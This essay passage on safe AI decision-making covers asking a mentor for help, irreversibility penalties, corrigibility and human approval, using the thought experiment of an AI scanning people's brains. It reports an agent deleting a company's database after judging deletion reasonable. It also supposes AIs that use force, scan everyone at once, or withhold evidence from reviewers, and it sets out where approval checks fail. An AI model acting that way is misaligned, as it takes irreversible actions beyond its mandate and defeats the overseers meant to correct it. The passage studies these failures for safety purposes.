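An agent can't always learn by trying things. Suppose it faces two unfamiliar buttons, one of which brings lasting benefits and the other a permanent disaster. Without further information, it can't know which to press. Plaut and two groups of colleagues studied what happens when the agent can ask a mentor to show it what the mentor would do.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, begin with a negative result. In general, even with a mentor who never causes a catastrophe, an agent either keeps asking for help constantly or is almost certain to cause one in the worst case. To do better, it needs further assumptions:

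- Advice carries over between similar situations. If the mentor's action was safe in one situation, using it in another adds a risk of at most a constant times the distance between them.
- The agent can tell how similar two situations are.
- The agent knows a set of possible policies that includes the mentor's, and the set is simple enough to learn.

The agent then takes the action it predicts the mentor would take, unless the situation is too far from any in which the mentor recommended that action, in which case it asks the mentor. As the number of decisions grows, the agent's total chance of causing a catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of decisions on which it asks falls towards zero.

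*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that also have to perform a task well and can never start again. The number of questions the agent asks grows roughly as *T*<sup>(2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)</sup>, where *T* is the number of decisions and *n* is the number of features that describe a situation. Ignoring constants, an agent making a million decisions would ask about 32,000 questions if one feature were enough and about 534,000 if it needed ten, and real situations have many more features than that. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because no one knows how to recognise unfamiliar situations reliably.

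The guarantee also depends on the mentor's judgment. If the mentor believes that scans preserve people, an agent that learns perfectly from the mentor will scan them. And if the agent has permission to scan volunteers, it may judge that scanning everyone is similar enough that it doesn't need to ask again.

### What developers ask of their models

In the constitution that describes how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic asks for special caution about potentially destructive actions, explaining that the moment before one is usually when pausing for human confirmation is most worth the delay. It also asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to correct AI systems or shut them down. In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to control the side effects of their work and tell users about them.

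These rules resemble the advice to wait when waiting keeps a choice open. They leave the model to judge which actions are destructive, so they can prevent a dangerous act only if the model recognises the danger. An agent running on a Claude model deleted PocketOS's database after judging that deletion was a reasonable step.

### When the AI thinks nothing has been lost

A penalty for irreversibility depends on the agent's model of the world. Suppose the scanning AI's model has three states for Anna: alive, stored as a scan, and gone. The penalty for scanning her is large if the model treats the scan as her death, but zero if the model includes a way for her to return from the scan, because every state then stays reachable. The false belief that Anna can return therefore makes scanning her attractive and also removes the penalty.

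An AI with some doubt about its theory would still count part of the penalty. If it were 99.9 per cent sure, it would count a thousandth. For a scan worth 10, the full penalty for losing Anna would then have to be above 10,000 to prevent the scan. But a penalty that counts every state equally treats breaking an egg much like killing a person, so one that large might also stop the AI from ever cooking with eggs.

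Developers could avoid relying on the AI's theory of survival by describing states physically. Scanning Anna ends the state in which her living brain is intact, whatever the AI believes about her survival. Attainable utility preservation has a similar advantage, because scanning her would make an auxiliary goal such as keeping her heart beating harder to achieve. Developers therefore have good reason to choose some of the auxiliary goals themselves and include ones that need living human bodies.

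A superintelligence might still expect to build Anna a new body from the scan, with every cell in its old place, so the original physical state would seem reachable too. If Olson is right about people, that body would belong to someone else, but a description of how matter is arranged can't represent the difference. To rule out the scan, developers would need either a rule about the act itself, such as never destroying a living person's brain, or a record of which body has existed continuously.

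Zhao and colleagues prove a more precise version of this limit. If two worlds differ in some important way but everything an agent can look up is the same in both, the agent is equally likely to act before asking anyone in either world, however clever it is. An extra safety check changes that probability by the same amount in both. For example, if no test can distinguish a world where scans preserve people from one where they don't, an AI can't scan only in the world where scans work. Any check that protects people where scans fail also delays whatever scanning would have achieved where they work.

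In Sophia Silva's case, the agent can resolve the doubt by asking the user which flight they meant, but nobody can tell the scanning AI whether Anna would survive.

Waghmare and Sufi's classification suggests a more practical rule. It puts any unrecognised act in the most serious class, and a saved copy lowers an act's class only if someone has confirmed the copy before the act. For people, this would mean treating a scan as irreversible until someone had shown that the person could be restored. Neither the AI's confidence nor an upload that behaved like Anna would be enough to show this.

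### Deaths that happen if the AI does nothing

A penalty measured against doing nothing doesn't count deaths that would happen anyway. If a patient is dying and the AI stands by, its penalty is zero. A reward for saving patients can correct this, but developers then have to balance it against the penalty.

The two main methods, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, also differ in how they penalise an AI for saving a patient's life. Relative reachability penalises only losses, so the AI incurs no penalty unless the rescue makes something else unreachable. Attainable utility preservation can penalise the rescue itself, because a living patient changes what the AI could achieve. This may be acceptable for a factory robot, but it is a serious fault in an AI doctor.

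Using the starting state as the baseline makes the AI responsible for preventing deaths, but creates a worse danger. An AI might use force to stop people from dying, just as the agent took the sushi to stop the customer from eating it. If the AI also believed that scanning people preserved them, it could reduce its penalty by scanning everyone before disease or old age killed them.

### What human approval can fix

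Researchers call an AI corrigible if it accepts correction and doesn't resist being switched off. Corrigibility is a valuable safeguard when harm happens in stages, because if an AI starts by scanning a few people against their will, others can stop it. But an AI that believes it is helping and expects no objections might scan everyone at once. Even if it would obey an order to stop, nobody would have time to give one.

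Requiring approval beforehand closes that gap, although it leaves others open.

| Limit | Does prior approval remove it? |
|---|---|
| The AI acts on its own certainty | Yes, if it can't go ahead without approval |
| Nobody has time to intervene | Yes, because the AI has to wait |
| The AI classes a fatal act as reversible | Only if the act needs approval whatever its class |
| The reviewer shares the false belief | No |
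| The AI leaves out evidence the reviewer needs | No, unless the reviewer can look for it independently |
| People die during the delay | No, and a slow decision makes it worse |

Reviewers also have limited attention. When Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 1,209 recorded tasks that involved no attack, the system would have asked for approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per task. People who approve many harmless acts may stop reading the requests carefully, so a request to do something fatal should look different and go to someone with more time.

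Better information can help more than another warning. When Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a shopping test, agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations if the search returned the second customer first. When the search also checked the customer's street, agents completed almost as many tasks as when there was only one customer. Reviewers of a proposed brain scan could likewise ask independent scientists which molecules it misses. That would address the factual part of the doubt, but more data would not answer the philosophical part.
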